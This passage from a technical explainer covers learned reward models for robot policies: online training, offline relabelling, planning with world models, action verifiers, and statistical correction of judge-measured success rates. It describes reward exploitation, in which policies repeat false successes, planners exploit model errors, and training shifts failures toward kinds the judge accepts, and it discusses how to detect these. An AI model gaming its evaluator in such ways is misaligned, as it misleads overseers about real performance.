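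For a task with two stages, a vision-language model first splits the instruction in two. When Robometer detects success in the first stage, the software gives π0 the second instruction and restarts the clock. The reward at each step is progress minus 2 in the first stage and progress minus 1 in the second. Rewards are between −2 and −1 in the first stage and no lower than −1 in the second, so even a badly scored step in the second stage gets at least as high a reward as any step in the first.

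The single-stage task was to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The two-stage task was to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Liang and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, and tested each policy 20 times. The intervals below are 95 percent Clopper–Pearson intervals calculated from their results. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* explains this method, which derives the range of plausible success rates directly from the binomial distribution.

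| Task | Policy | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | π0 before training | 20% | 6–44% |
| Bowl | Trained with RoboReward | 55% | 32–77% |
| Bowl | Trained with Robometer | 85% | 62–97% |
| Corn and lid | π0 before training | 20% | 6–44% |
| Corn and lid | Trained with RoboReward | 20% | 6–44% |
| Corn and lid | Trained with Robometer | 70% | 46–88% |

Robometer clearly improved π0 on both tasks. Its lead over RoboReward is convincing on the second task but less so on the first, where two equally good policies would differ by this much about 8 percent of the time. The intervals also account only for chance variation in the test trials, and a second training run with the same reward model might produce a better or worse policy.

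### Why false successes do so much damage

The rewards recorded during training on the bowl task explain the gap better than the test scores do. RoboReward marked 51 attempts as successful, 45 of them wrongly. Robometer marked 18, all correctly. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Each such mistake ended the attempt early and rewarded the behaviour that caused it. In the two-stage task, RoboReward often counted corn that landed near the pot as a success, and after training the robot dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack.

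Under the reward that Liang and colleagues used, a false success gives the robot as much reward as a real one and also ends the penalty for each further step. A missed success is usually less harmful, because the robot loses some reward but doesn't learn a wrong way to finish.

False successes matter most when the policy is weak. If the policy succeeds with probability $s$, and the detector accepts a share $t$ of real successes and a share $f$ of failures, then the share of declared successes that are real is

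$$\frac{s\,t}{s\,t + (1 - s) f}.$$

With $s = 0.2$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, 69 percent of the declared successes are real. If the policy succeeds only 5 percent of the time, the share falls to 32 percent, and most of the attempts the robot learns to repeat are failures. Frequent checking makes this worse. A detector with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm at each check will accept a failed attempt 26 percent of the time if it makes 30 independent checks.

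The comparison puts RoboReward at a disadvantage because its developers designed it to score complete attempts, while Liang and colleagues also used it to decide when to stop. They used the version with 4 billion parameters too. Lee and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version in its intended role, with one score at the end of each attempt. They trained a different robot arm by diffusion steering for 6,000 steps on each of two tasks. For comparison, they repeated the training with a person who rewarded success and with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5:

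| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

These rates also come from 20 trials each, so the person's lead over RoboReward could be due to chance on either task. The two learned models rank in the same order here as on RoboReward's benchmark, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

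### Speed and unfamiliar behaviour

Wu and colleagues trained their reward models from an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, on frames labelled by elapsed time. One model estimates progress in steps of 0.1, another predicts whether the task is complete, and a third compares the current image with an earlier one. In simulation, they used each model to improve a pretrained policy with PPO over about 768,000 steps. They queried the reward model every ten steps and reused its last output in between.

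| Reward during training | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 55.6 ± 3.3% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7 ± 1.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, progress | 58.9 ± 2.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, completion | 57.0 ± 2.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, comparison with an earlier image | 56.6 ± 1.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, sum of all three | 55.3 ± 1.9% |
| Robometer | 57.4 ± 1.2% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 53.4 ± 1.9% |
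| TOPReward | 51.1 ± 1.6% |

The test can barely distinguish between good rewards, since even the simulator's own reward added only 5 points. The ± figures show how much one trained policy varied over five rounds of testing and don't include differences between training runs. Specialised training also did not improve the completion reward. The original vision-language model, given the same instructions, reached 57.6 percent. RoboReward and TOPReward left the policy worse than it started, which suggests that a poor reward can do harm.

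Adding the three rewards together did worse than using any one of them alone. The rewards have different units and react to different things, so whichever one varies most dominates a plain sum.

A progress query took 0.36 seconds, while a comparison took about 7 seconds because the model wrote out its reasoning first. Training with one query every ten steps needs about 76,800 queries. A single graphics card answering them one at a time would take under 8 hours for progress queries and more than 6 days for comparisons. Querying less often saves time, but the stored answer goes out of date. When Wu and colleagues reused each comparison for 16 steps instead of 10, the success rate fell from 56.6 to 52.6 percent. With the progress reward, it fell by only about 2 points.

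On a physical robot, progress rewards can arrive late, as they did in the system of Liang and colleagues, but success must be detected promptly because the robot keeps moving until the attempt ends and may undo its work.

Live training also produces behaviour that the reward model has never seen. A robot that explores will push objects off the table, jam its gripper against the rack or grasp the wrong cup. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on failures and mismatched instructions partly for this reason. To test whether this helps a policy learn, they used versions of Robometer trained only on simulated data. On two new simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, a policy learned faster with the full version than with versions that lacked failed attempts or comparisons. With the full version, it needed a quarter to a half as much practice as with a reward for success alone.

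A policy in training may also learn to exploit errors in the reward model. Wu and colleagues saw no sign of this in simulation. Their progress model distinguished successful from failed attempts better for the trained policy (area under the curve of 0.95) than for the original policy (0.87). But the trained policy had improved by only about 3 points and probably behaved much as before, so longer training could still reveal errors that this test missed.

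### Labelling recordings with rewards

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded attempts, without collecting new ones. The recordings contain camera images and movements but often no rewards. A reward model can add rewards afterwards and relabel the same recordings for another task. For example, a video of a robot carrying a bowl past a drawer shows progress towards "put the bowl on the plate" but none towards "open the drawer".

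In 2019, Cabi and co-workers introduced reward sketching, a way to collect training data for reward models. A person watches a recording of a robot and draws a curve showing how well the task is going. A reward model learns from these curves and then labels a much larger collection of recordings, which is used for offline reinforcement learning. A single curve over a 200-frame video gives a value for each frame, and it can fall when the robot drops something, though Zhang and colleagues describe the curves in their survey as a coarse substitute for labelling every moment.

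Two people may draw different reward curves for the same attempt, one peaking at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, but still agree on which moments were better. A reward model that learns the order of frames within each recording therefore avoids some of this disagreement. However, that order doesn't show how one recording compares with another, just as ranking answers to the same prompt doesn't show how answers to different prompts compare. This is a problem for offline reinforcement learning, which uses all the recordings together.

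Liang and colleagues tested Robometer's labels with a method called implicit Q-learning. It estimates $Q(s, a)$, the total reward to expect after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$, the total to expect from that state before choosing an action. The difference is the action's advantage:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).$$

The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with each action weighted by $e^{A/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.2$, an action with an advantage of 0.2 has a weight of 2.7, and one with an advantage of −0.2 has a weight of 0.37. Good actions in a failed attempt therefore get more weight than bad actions in a successful one.

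Frequent rewards help because they let the method focus on the near future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.00003 of its value, so a reward for success alone would have almost no effect on the estimated value of early actions in a long attempt. A discount factor of 0.99 raises that fraction to about 0.37, but makes the estimates depend on many more uncertain steps. A progress reward gives feedback within a few steps, which makes it easier to combine a good start from one recording with a good finish from another.

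The experiment used a small robot arm that was not in Robometer's training data. For one task, putting bread in an oven, Liang and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 45 failures. For the other, putting a red bowl on a blue plate, they used 20 successes and 15 failures, plus the same numbers for each of two other tasks in the same cluttered scene. They tried three discount factors with each kind of reward. Robometer worked best at the lowest, 0.9, and its success rates averaged 2.4 times those of the best alternative. RoboReward, which scores attempts on five levels, did no better than a reward for success alone. Liang and colleagues attribute this to its coarse scores and to the high scores it gave poor attempts.

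### Choosing and weighting recordings for imitation

Many developers avoid value functions altogether and use the reward model to decide which recordings a policy should imitate, and how closely. Ordinary imitation gives every recorded action the same weight. Weighted imitation minimises

$$-\sum_t w_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $w_t$ is larger for actions that the reward model favours. SARM, the progress model from 2025 that divides long tasks into stages, came with a method of this kind. If the weight is the progress gained over the next second, a stretch in which the robot goes from 0.30 to 0.38 has a weight of 0.08, while a fumble that leaves progress unchanged has none.

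The weights depend heavily on how progress is labeled. If a progress model only outputs the fraction of the recording that has elapsed, every second of a demonstration appears to make the same progress, and the weights are useless. With SARM's stages, a fast grasp makes more progress per second than a slow one, so it has more influence on training. Weighting by progress has a drawback, because some necessary actions, such as moving the gripper out of the way, may make no measured progress at the time.

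Wu and colleagues applied a simpler version to a policy's own attempts. For each of four tasks on real robots, they recorded 60 attempts and scored up to ten frames from each. An attempt's score was the average of its three highest frames, which reduces the effect of a single bad estimate. They duplicated the attempts with the most convincing scores, cut others off shortly after their point of greatest progress, and discarded the rest. Then they fine-tuned the policy on what remained and tested it 60 times:

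| Task | Before | Scored by the original vision-language model | Scored by the trained progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe in bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can on cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Tissue out of box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The original model's scores made the policy worse on two tasks, so the gains can't come simply from extra fine-tuning, and the choice of attempts matters. With 60 trials, the gain on the can task could be chance, but the gain on the tissue task is far too large to be. A policy that succeeds 8 percent of the time would produce about five successes in 60 attempts, so a few good examples may have been enough for the tissue task.

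A reward model can also find useful examples in unlabelled recordings. Liang and colleagues took 50 long recordings of a two-armed robot performing five tasks in random order, and cut them into 615 segments. For a given instruction, they kept the 100 segments in which Robometer's progress estimates rose most steadily over time. They also tried ranking the segments by having Robometer compare them in pairs, which takes up to 188,805 comparisons, while the first method takes 615 evaluations. Both methods found many relevant segments.

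Policies for stirring a pot and opening a drawer succeeded on average 4.5 times as often after fine-tuning on the selected segments as after training on the best alternative selection. The alternative methods, which included a general image–text model and a method designed for retrieval, also found many segments of the right task, but more of these were failures. In a smaller test with known labels, each method chose five recordings for "unzip the pencil case" from a set containing three successes, two partial successes and two failures at that task, as well as recordings of other tasks. Selection by Robometer's progress scores returned all three successes and both partial successes. Selection by RoboReward's scores returned both failures and three recordings of other tasks.

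### Keeping the failures

Discarding poor attempts loses information that a policy could learn from. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, instead keeps them when training π\*0.6, a 2025 policy that learns from experience. It conditions the policy on estimated advantage. Each recorded action is labeled "good" if its advantage was above a threshold and "bad" otherwise, and the policy learns which actions go with which label. When the robot works on its own, the policy always receives the "good" label.

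Liang and colleagues describe the value function behind these estimates as a measure of distance to the goal. If the value of a state is minus the number of steps left to reach the goal, and each step gives a reward of −1, the advantage of a stretch of behaviour is the reduction in distance minus the number of steps taken. A robot that takes 50 steps to go from 200 steps away to 120 has an advantage of $80 - 50 = 30$. If the same 50 steps bring it only 20 steps closer, the advantage is $20 - 50 = -30$.

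The effect of the label follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the recorded attempts grasp a mug by the handle 30 percent of the time and by the rim 70 percent. Handle grasps get the good label 80 percent of the time and rim grasps 20 percent. Among actions with the good label, the share of handle grasps is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 63\%.$$

Ordinary imitation would produce handle grasps only 30 percent of the time. The policy still learns how objects look and move from the rim grasps, but it associates most of those grasps with the other label.

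All these uses of recordings work with a slow reward model, and they limit the harm from a false success. A recording wrongly judged a success adds only one bad example, whereas a robot in live training repeats the rewarded behaviour and may receive the same false reward each time.

A reward model must score recordings consistently across people, cameras and laboratories. Suppose two operators each record 25 good attempts and 25 poor ones, and the good attempts should score 0.2 higher than the poor ones. If the model scores everything from the first operator's camera 0.25 too high, keeping the highest-scoring half selects all of the first operator's attempts, including the poor ones, and none of the second operator's. On a single robot with a fixed camera, the same error would shift every score equally and would not affect a reward based on changes in score.

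Failed attempts need consistent scores too. A reward model trained only on successes may give a high score to the end of any long recording, and weighted imitation would then teach the robot to repeat its failures.

### The case for simulation

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning for robots should take place mainly in simulators. In *Vedder, in The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*,

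 the forecast is that robot policies will develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. Engineers would build simulations of real scenes, train the policy there and return it to the physical robot. Vedder agrees that imitation alone leaves robots unreliable, and considers it impractical for people to correct them on every new task.

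A simulator largely removes the need for a learned reward model when success depends on where objects are. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* lists object positions, contact forces and the robot's exact state among the quantities a simulator provides. A simulator can also reset itself, whereas a person had to put the bowl back in the rack after every attempt in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. The final policy doesn't need the simulator's extra information. Slides from Stanford (2026) describe training a "teacher" policy with full access to the simulator, then training a "student" policy to do the same using the robot's own sensors.

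The approach works well for walking. According to Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the company Figure collected years' worth of simulated practice in a few hours, and its robot then walked without further adjustment. Hammering a nail is harder because small errors in the simulated forces between hand and hammer can produce a technique that fails in reality. The article argues that most valuable tasks are more like hammering, and cites rope and a half-full glass of wine as things that are hard to simulate.

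It is not yet known how accurate a simulator has to be. *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post on simulation and control, mentions a study of autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car did as well as a more accurate one. Companies are trying to make realistic simulations cheaper to build. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated variations, though the company has a commercial interest in the method.

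There is a stronger case for simulation when objects are rigid and a program can check the goal, because simulated practice takes few resources and the reward is exact. Learned rewards are easier to justify for tasks involving liquids, cloth or delicate contact, which are hard to simulate accurately. Forty minutes of real practice improved π0 substantially, so training on physical robots need not require years of experience if the starting policy is good.

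Developers also have to decide what to reward, even when a program can read the simulator's state. A program can check that a towel lies inside a square, but a neat fold is harder to define, and the simulated Walker described earlier got the maximum score from a hand-written reward while hopping on one leg. Developers can use a learned reward inside a simulator for such qualities. Wu and colleagues used one for ordinary manipulation tasks, and their progress reward came within 2 points of the simulator's own reward.

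## Choosing robot actions by predicted outcome

A robot can also use a reward model while it works to choose its next movement, without further training of its policy. One way is planning, in which a network called a world model predicts future camera images from the current image and each possible sequence of actions, and the reward model scores the predicted images. The other is action verification, in which a policy proposes several actions and a learned scorer ranks them without predicting any images.

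Both resemble best-of-n sampling for text, but a robot has to choose many times during one task, and each choice determines the situation it faces at the next one.

### The planning loop

The usual form of planning is model predictive control, which repeats four steps:

1. Take the current camera image $s_0$ and generate many candidate action sequences $a_1, \dots, a_H$.
2. For each sequence, use the world model $f$ to predict the resulting images, $\hat s_t = f(\hat s_{t-1}, a_t)$, starting from $\hat s_0 = s_0$.
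3. Score the predicted images with the reward model $\hat r$ and pick the sequence with the highest total.
4. Carry out only the first part of that sequence, then take a new image and start again.

The third step looks for

$$\max_{a_1, \dots, a_H} \; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1}\, \hat r(\hat s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The simplest planner draws the candidates at random. The cross-entropy method draws a batch, keeps the best-scoring sequences, draws new ones close to them and repeats. If both networks are differentiable, a planner can instead follow the gradient of the total score with respect to the actions.

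Suppose a robot holds a cup 60 cm from a tray, moves 10 cm per step and plans three steps ahead. Let progress be 1 minus the distance to the tray in metres:

| Candidate | Predicted distance after three steps | Reward for success only | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the tray | 30 cm | 0 | 0.70 |
| Towards the tray, with a pause | 40 cm | 0 | 0.60 |
| Sideways | 67 cm | 0 | 0.33 |
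| Away from the tray | 90 cm | 0 | 0.10 |

No candidate reaches the tray, so a reward that is 0 until success would score them all 0, while a reward for progress can still rank them. A plan of six steps could reach the tray, but if the robot can move in six directions, only one random sequence in 46,656 goes straight there. Predictions also tend to get worse the further ahead they go.

The scorer in this loop takes only images as input, not motor commands, so it can learn from videos of people. In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) trained a network on many human videos and a few robot ones to classify whether two videos show the same task. A person specifies a new task with one video of someone doing it, and the planner searches for the action sequence whose predicted video best matches it. In new settings and on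 new tasks, adding the human videos raised the success rate by 15 to 20 percentage points over training on robot videos alone.

VIP, from 2023, uses a picture of the goal instead. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, it learns a representation of images in which the distance to the goal reflects how easily the robot can reach the goal. A planner can use that distance as a graded reward.

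### Robometer with DreamZero

Liang and colleagues combined Robometer with a world model called DreamZero, which generates a video of a possible future and the actions that would produce it. Each sample covers 1.6 seconds and contains 24 actions. Normally the robot carries out the actions from a single sample. In the combined system, DreamZero generates six samples, Robometer estimates the progress shown in each, and the robot carries out the actions from the highest-scoring one.

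The task was to put an ice cream on a pink plate among many plates of other colours. DreamZero alone usually chose the wrong plate and succeeded in 20 percent of attempts. With Robometer, it succeeded in 70 percent. Each figure comes from only 10 trials, and two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about 7 percent of the time.

The size of the gain is plausible, though. If 20 percent of DreamZero's samples head for the right plate, the chance that at least one of six independent samples does is $1 - 0.8^6$, or 74 percent. The task also suits the method, because a video of the wrong plate looks clearly different from a video of the right one. The experiment doesn't show whether Robometer could choose between two slightly different grasps of the same object.

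The system needs about 28 seconds on a powerful graphics card to choose 1.6 seconds of movement. Robometer takes at most one second of the 28, and DreamZero's video generation takes nearly all the rest. The delay does no harm when the plates stay still, but it makes the system too slow to catch anything that rolls.

### Ranking actions without predicting images

An action verifier does not need to generate video. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) trained a value function on about 175,000 recorded demonstrations and used it to choose among the actions that existing robot policies proposed. They gave the last three steps of every recording a reward of 0 and all earlier steps −1.

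These rewards don't distinguish one early step from another, but the value function learned from them does. With a discount factor of 0.98 and $n$ penalised steps still to go, the value is

$$-\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} 0.98^k = -\frac{1 - 0.98^n}{0.02}.$$

The value is −27.7 for 40 steps and −28.2 for 41, so wasting a step lowers it slightly. A value function can therefore rank actions long before the task succeeds, without anyone labelling progress.

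At each step on a real robot arm, a small open policy called Octo proposed 50 actions and the arm carried out the one with the highest value. Average success on six tasks rose from 24 to 44 percent, with 20 trials per task. Much of the benefit came from better gripper timing. In one task, Octo tended to drop a mushroom before reaching the cloth. Choosing by value kept the gripper closed longer, which doubled success on that task to 70 percent.

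Nakamoto and colleagues tested in simulation whether the proposals and the method of choosing among them both mattered. In a task of moving an aubergine into a basket, Octo succeeded 49 percent of the time, and choosing at random among its proposals made no difference. Choosing by value raised success to 84 percent. When the proposals were random actions, choosing by value never succeeded, because none of the actions were good.

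Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, used a much larger verifier, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. To train it, they sampled actions from a policy at moments from recorded demonstrations. They then paired the actions and labelled the one closer to the demonstrator's action as better. This produced 20 million comparisons with no human labelling. In familiar settings, training on comparisons worked about as well as training the model to predict an action's distance from the demonstrator's directly, and it worked better in new settings.

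While the robot is working, OpenVLA, a robot policy of the same size, proposes five actions. The software fits a normal distribution to the five movements and draws 16 candidates from it, which is faster than having OpenVLA generate all 16. Every candidate gets the gripper setting, open or closed, that is most common among the five proposals, so the verifier can't correct the timing of the gripper, which was where Octo gained most. Using a single normal distribution could also cause problems when there are two good routes. If some proposals pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, many of the candidates will head straight for it, and the verifier has to reject them.

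Kwok and colleagues tested the system on four real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, ten times each. The success rate rose from 35 to 60 percent, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time. The success rate was 30 percent when they replaced the verifier with the value function of Nakamoto and colleagues. Nakamoto and colleagues had warned that their value function would have difficulty with entirely new objects and instructions, because its training data came from only two kinds of robot.

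| System | Candidates per decision | Time per decision | Success without and with scoring | Trials of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value function with Octo | 50 | 0.12 seconds | 24% and 44% | 120 |
| RoboMonkey with OpenVLA | 16 | 0.65 seconds | 35% and 60% | 40 |
| Robometer with DreamZero | 6 | 28 seconds | 20% and 70% | 10 |

The tasks and policies differ between the rows, so the gains don't show which method is best. In simulation the gains were smaller. RoboMonkey added 9 percentage points on four tasks close to its training data, but Kwok and colleagues reported the best of several settings for each task, so a user should expect a somewhat smaller gain. After further training of both the policy and the verifier, RoboMonkey added 7 points on ten longer tasks, though three of those improved by a point or less.

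### Small differences and short deadlines

As with best-of-n for text, the scorer only has to rank the candidates correctly, but the differences between them can be tiny. In a 40-second task, 1.6 seconds of movement adds 0.04 of the total progress on average. A scorer with only five levels would give most candidates the same score. A planner that follows gradients also needs the score to change smoothly as the predicted image changes.

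A score that changes smoothly can still favor the wrong action. In the aubergine task, a wall stands between the robot and the basket, and a planner that looks a few steps ahead and rewards closeness to the basket would drive the arm into the wall. The robot has to move up before it moves across, so the score has to rise during the upward movement too. Liang and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction affects whether the score rises as the task proceeds. On a coffee-making task with several stages, Robometer's progress estimates stalled or fell when the instruction was brief, and rose steadily when it spelled out the steps. They showed this for only one task.

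The time available to choose an action depends on the robot. The arm used by Nakamoto and colleagues takes a new action every 0.2 seconds. Octo alone needs 0.075 seconds to produce an action, and choosing among 50 candidates increases this to 0.12 seconds, which is within the limit. The value function that scores the candidates has only 26 million parameters. RoboMonkey's verifier takes 0.35 seconds to score 16 candidates, and the whole system makes about 1.5 decisions per second, so an object moving at 10 cm per second travels more than 6 cm between decisions. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too slow for tasks that require rapid control.

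### How a search exploits two models at once

Over-optimisation also affects the choice of actions. Nakamoto and colleagues varied the number of candidate actions on the aubergine task and compared value functions trained with implicit Q-learning and with Cal-QL, which lowers the values of actions unlike those in the recordings. Octo alone succeeded 49 percent of the time.

| Candidates | Implicit Q-learning | Cal-QL |
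|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 77% |
| 30 | 47% | 81% |
| 50 | 42% | 84% |
| 100 | 35% | 63% |

With implicit Q-learning, choosing among 30 or more candidates was worse than not choosing at all. Cal-QL delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Kwok and colleagues report that RoboMonkey's choices kept getting closer to the demonstrator's actions up to 64 candidates, while those of the older value function got worse beyond 8. But they trained their verifier to judge this same closeness, and an action can be good without being close to the demonstrator's.

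In planning, the world model's errors add to the reward model's. The world model may predict that a cup slides through the side of a box, and a reward model that correctly recognises a cup in a box will score the image highly. Or the world model may produce a blurred image, unlike any real one, that the reward model happens to score highly. The planner can't distinguish either case from real success.

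Replanning helps because a real camera image soon replaces the predicted one and shows that the cup is still outside the box. But replanning can't undo a spill, and if the two models make the same errors from the new image, the robot may repeat the failed attempt.

### Asking people to judge imagined behaviour

One way to find these errors before they do damage is to search for them deliberately. In ReQueST, a method that Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, the software uses the world model to construct behaviour that never took place and asks a person to label it. Each query is the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

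$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the world model and $J$ measures how useful a label would be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$. One favours trajectories on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and another favours trajectories unlike those already labelled. A third looks for the highest predicted reward. If the person sees that such a trajectory is actually bad, the label corrects an error that a planner would have exploited. The fourth looks for the lowest predicted reward, which produces examples of danger without putting anything in danger.

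The weight $\lambda$ keeps the queries realistic. In a car-racing game, the method worked best when every query had to follow the world model, since a person can't judge a meaningless picture. In a simple navigation task, it worked only when queries could depart from the world model. The agent practised in one corner of a map but started the test in the opposite corner, near a trap. ReQueST learned about the trap from imagined visits and never entered it, whereas agents whose reward models learned from real practice failed 75 percent of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed this task so that real practice would hardly ever reach the trap, and a program answered the queries in place of a person.

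*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested the method with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors first spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid the edge, and the researchers trained a world model on the recordings. One contractor then drew reward curves for 500 short predicted videos of random behaviour. The researchers trained a reward model on these curves, then followed its gradient back through the world model to find actions with especially high or low predicted rewards. They made 200 more videos this way, and the contractor drew curves for those too. Drawing all the curves took 10 hours.

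The reward model was trained on predicted images, so it scored the same kind of image during planning as in training. The planner compared 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one, and planned again. On average the agent ate two of the three apples. The method led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent has to fall off the edge to learn about it. That comparison includes the contractors' own falls, which made up most of the falls that remained.

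The reward curves rose as the agent approached an apple, so the agent would have earned the most reward by standing beside one indefinitely, like the robot that hovers over the tray. To prevent this, Rahtz and colleagues programmed a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward was high and then dropped sharply within 15 steps. The predicted reward drops this way when the agent eats an apple and it disappears.

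An error that human labels can't correct can also trigger the bonus. If the world model leaves a nearby apple out of the next image, the reward drops in the same way, and the planner counts the bonus even though the apple is still there. A person labelling that image would correctly report that it contains no apple. Correcting the prediction requires more recordings of what happens near apples.

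## Measuring policies and detecting failures

A reward model can help a developer determine which of two robot policies succeeds more often, and help a person supervising a robot notice when the current attempt is going wrong. Neither use changes the policy, but a wrong score can still lead the developer to keep the worse policy or the supervisor to stop a robot that was doing well.

A judge can be too unreliable to detect individual failures but still useful for measuring a policy's success rate. For example, a judge that misses one success in ten and accepts one failure in five is a poor guide to any single attempt. But if the developer knows those error rates and they stay the same, the developer can correct for them and estimate the success rate accurately from the judge's verdicts on thousands of attempts.

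### Correcting a measured success rate

Let $p$ be a policy's true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge accepts (the true positive rate), and $f$ the share of failures that it accepts (the false positive rate). The judge then reports a success rate of

$$q = p\,t + (1 - p)\,f.$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, a policy that succeeds 50 percent of the time appears to succeed 55 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 80 percent appears to succeed 76 percent. The true difference of 30 points shrinks to 21 because the judge's errors scale every difference by $t - f = 0.7$. The judge overrates policies whose true success rate is below about 67 percent and underrates those above it.

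Solving for $p$ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}.$$

People label a sample of attempts that the judge has also scored, which provides estimates of $t$, the share of real successes the judge accepts, and $f$, the share of failures it accepts. If the judge accepts 90 of 100 real successes and 20 of 100 failures, and it accepts 76 percent of a policy's attempts, the policy's estimated success rate is $(0.76 - 0.2)/(0.9 - 0.2) = 80$ percent.

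The corrected success rate is uncertain partly because the labeled sample used to correct it is limited. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of its examples, about 200 labels make the interval narrower than 10 points, but the corrected success rate is zero, so the interval extends only upward. The paper also shows that the best split of labels between successes and failures depends on the policy. If the policy rarely succeeds, the false positive rate matters most, so people should label more failures.

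A second method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate error rates. People label a random sample of the policy's attempts. The developer subtracts the judge's acceptance rate on that sample from the people's rate, then adds the difference to the judge's rate on all attempts. Suppose the judge accepts 60 percent of 2,000 attempts. In a random sample of 200 of them, it accepts 122 (61 percent) and people accept 110 (55 percent). The difference is −6 points, so the estimate is 54 percent.

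For a policy that succeeds half the time, the judge described above and a very large number of judged attempts, 200 human labels give these margins of error:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| People's labels alone, ignoring the judge | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, from 100 successes and 100 failures | ±7.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.3 points |

For a single policy, the Rogan–Gladen correction is no better here than ignoring the judge. It saves work when the developer can reuse the same $t$ and $f$ for many policies, which requires the judge to err at the same rates on all of them.

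### When the judge's errors differ between policies

Suppose policy A succeeds 50 percent of the time and policy B 45 percent. A usually fails by missing the object, and the judge accepts 20 percent of its failures. B usually drops the object just beside its target, and the judge accepts 40 percent of those failures. It accepts 90 percent of real successes for both:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
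| True success rate | 50% | 45% |
| Judge's reading | 55% | 62.5% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 61% |

The worse policy appears better, and the correction widens its false lead from 7.5 points to 11. Dividing by $t - f$ enlarges the effect of any mismatch in the error rates, most of all for weak judges.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with language models answering exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's $t - f$ was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one of the two subjects tested, correcting both models with shared error rates ranked the weaker one higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring $t - f$ separately for each model before sharing a correction, though this requires some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

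Prediction-powered inference avoids the problem if people label a fresh sample for each policy. Judging more attempts doesn't help, because it only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### Why the training reward should not grade the result

Training against a reward model can create this mismatch, because it favours behaviour that the model accepts, including failures misclassified as successes. Suppose a policy succeeds 20 percent of the time, and the reward model accepts 90 percent of its successes and 10 percent of its failures. The measured success rate is then 26 percent. If training leaves the true success rate unchanged but shifts the failures towards a kind that the model accepts 60 percent of the time, the measured rate rises to 66 percent. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 70 percent, even further from the true 20 percent. In the bowl experiment by Liang and colleagues,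 most of the successes that RoboReward reported during training were false.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, advises against evaluating the final policy with the learned reward used to train it. It recommends using an independent judge, different sensors or a sample of human labels instead. *SOLE-R1* (2026), for example, trains policies only on scores from its video reward model, then tests them against conditions that neither the policy nor the reward model can access, such as whether a drawer has closed to within a set tolerance.

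A second reward model may not catch the first one's errors. Robometer and RoboReward were both built from Qwen3-VL models and trained on overlapping data, so a policy that exploits an error in one may also get undeserved reward from the other. If the task involves a drawer, a sensor inside it is unlikely to share a camera-based model's mistakes.

People should check a random sample of both accepted and rejected attempts, because checking only accepted ones reveals false successes but not missed successes. If they check 30 accepted attempts and find no mistakes, up to about 10 percent of all accepted attempts could still be false successes.

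Choosing among checkpoints is also optimisation, even though it involves no training. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 50 checkpoints is applying best-of-50 selection to policies, so that checkpoint's score is probably too high. Retesting it with new attempts removes the part of the excess due to luck, but detecting the judge's errors requires a different judge.

### Automatic evaluation on real robots

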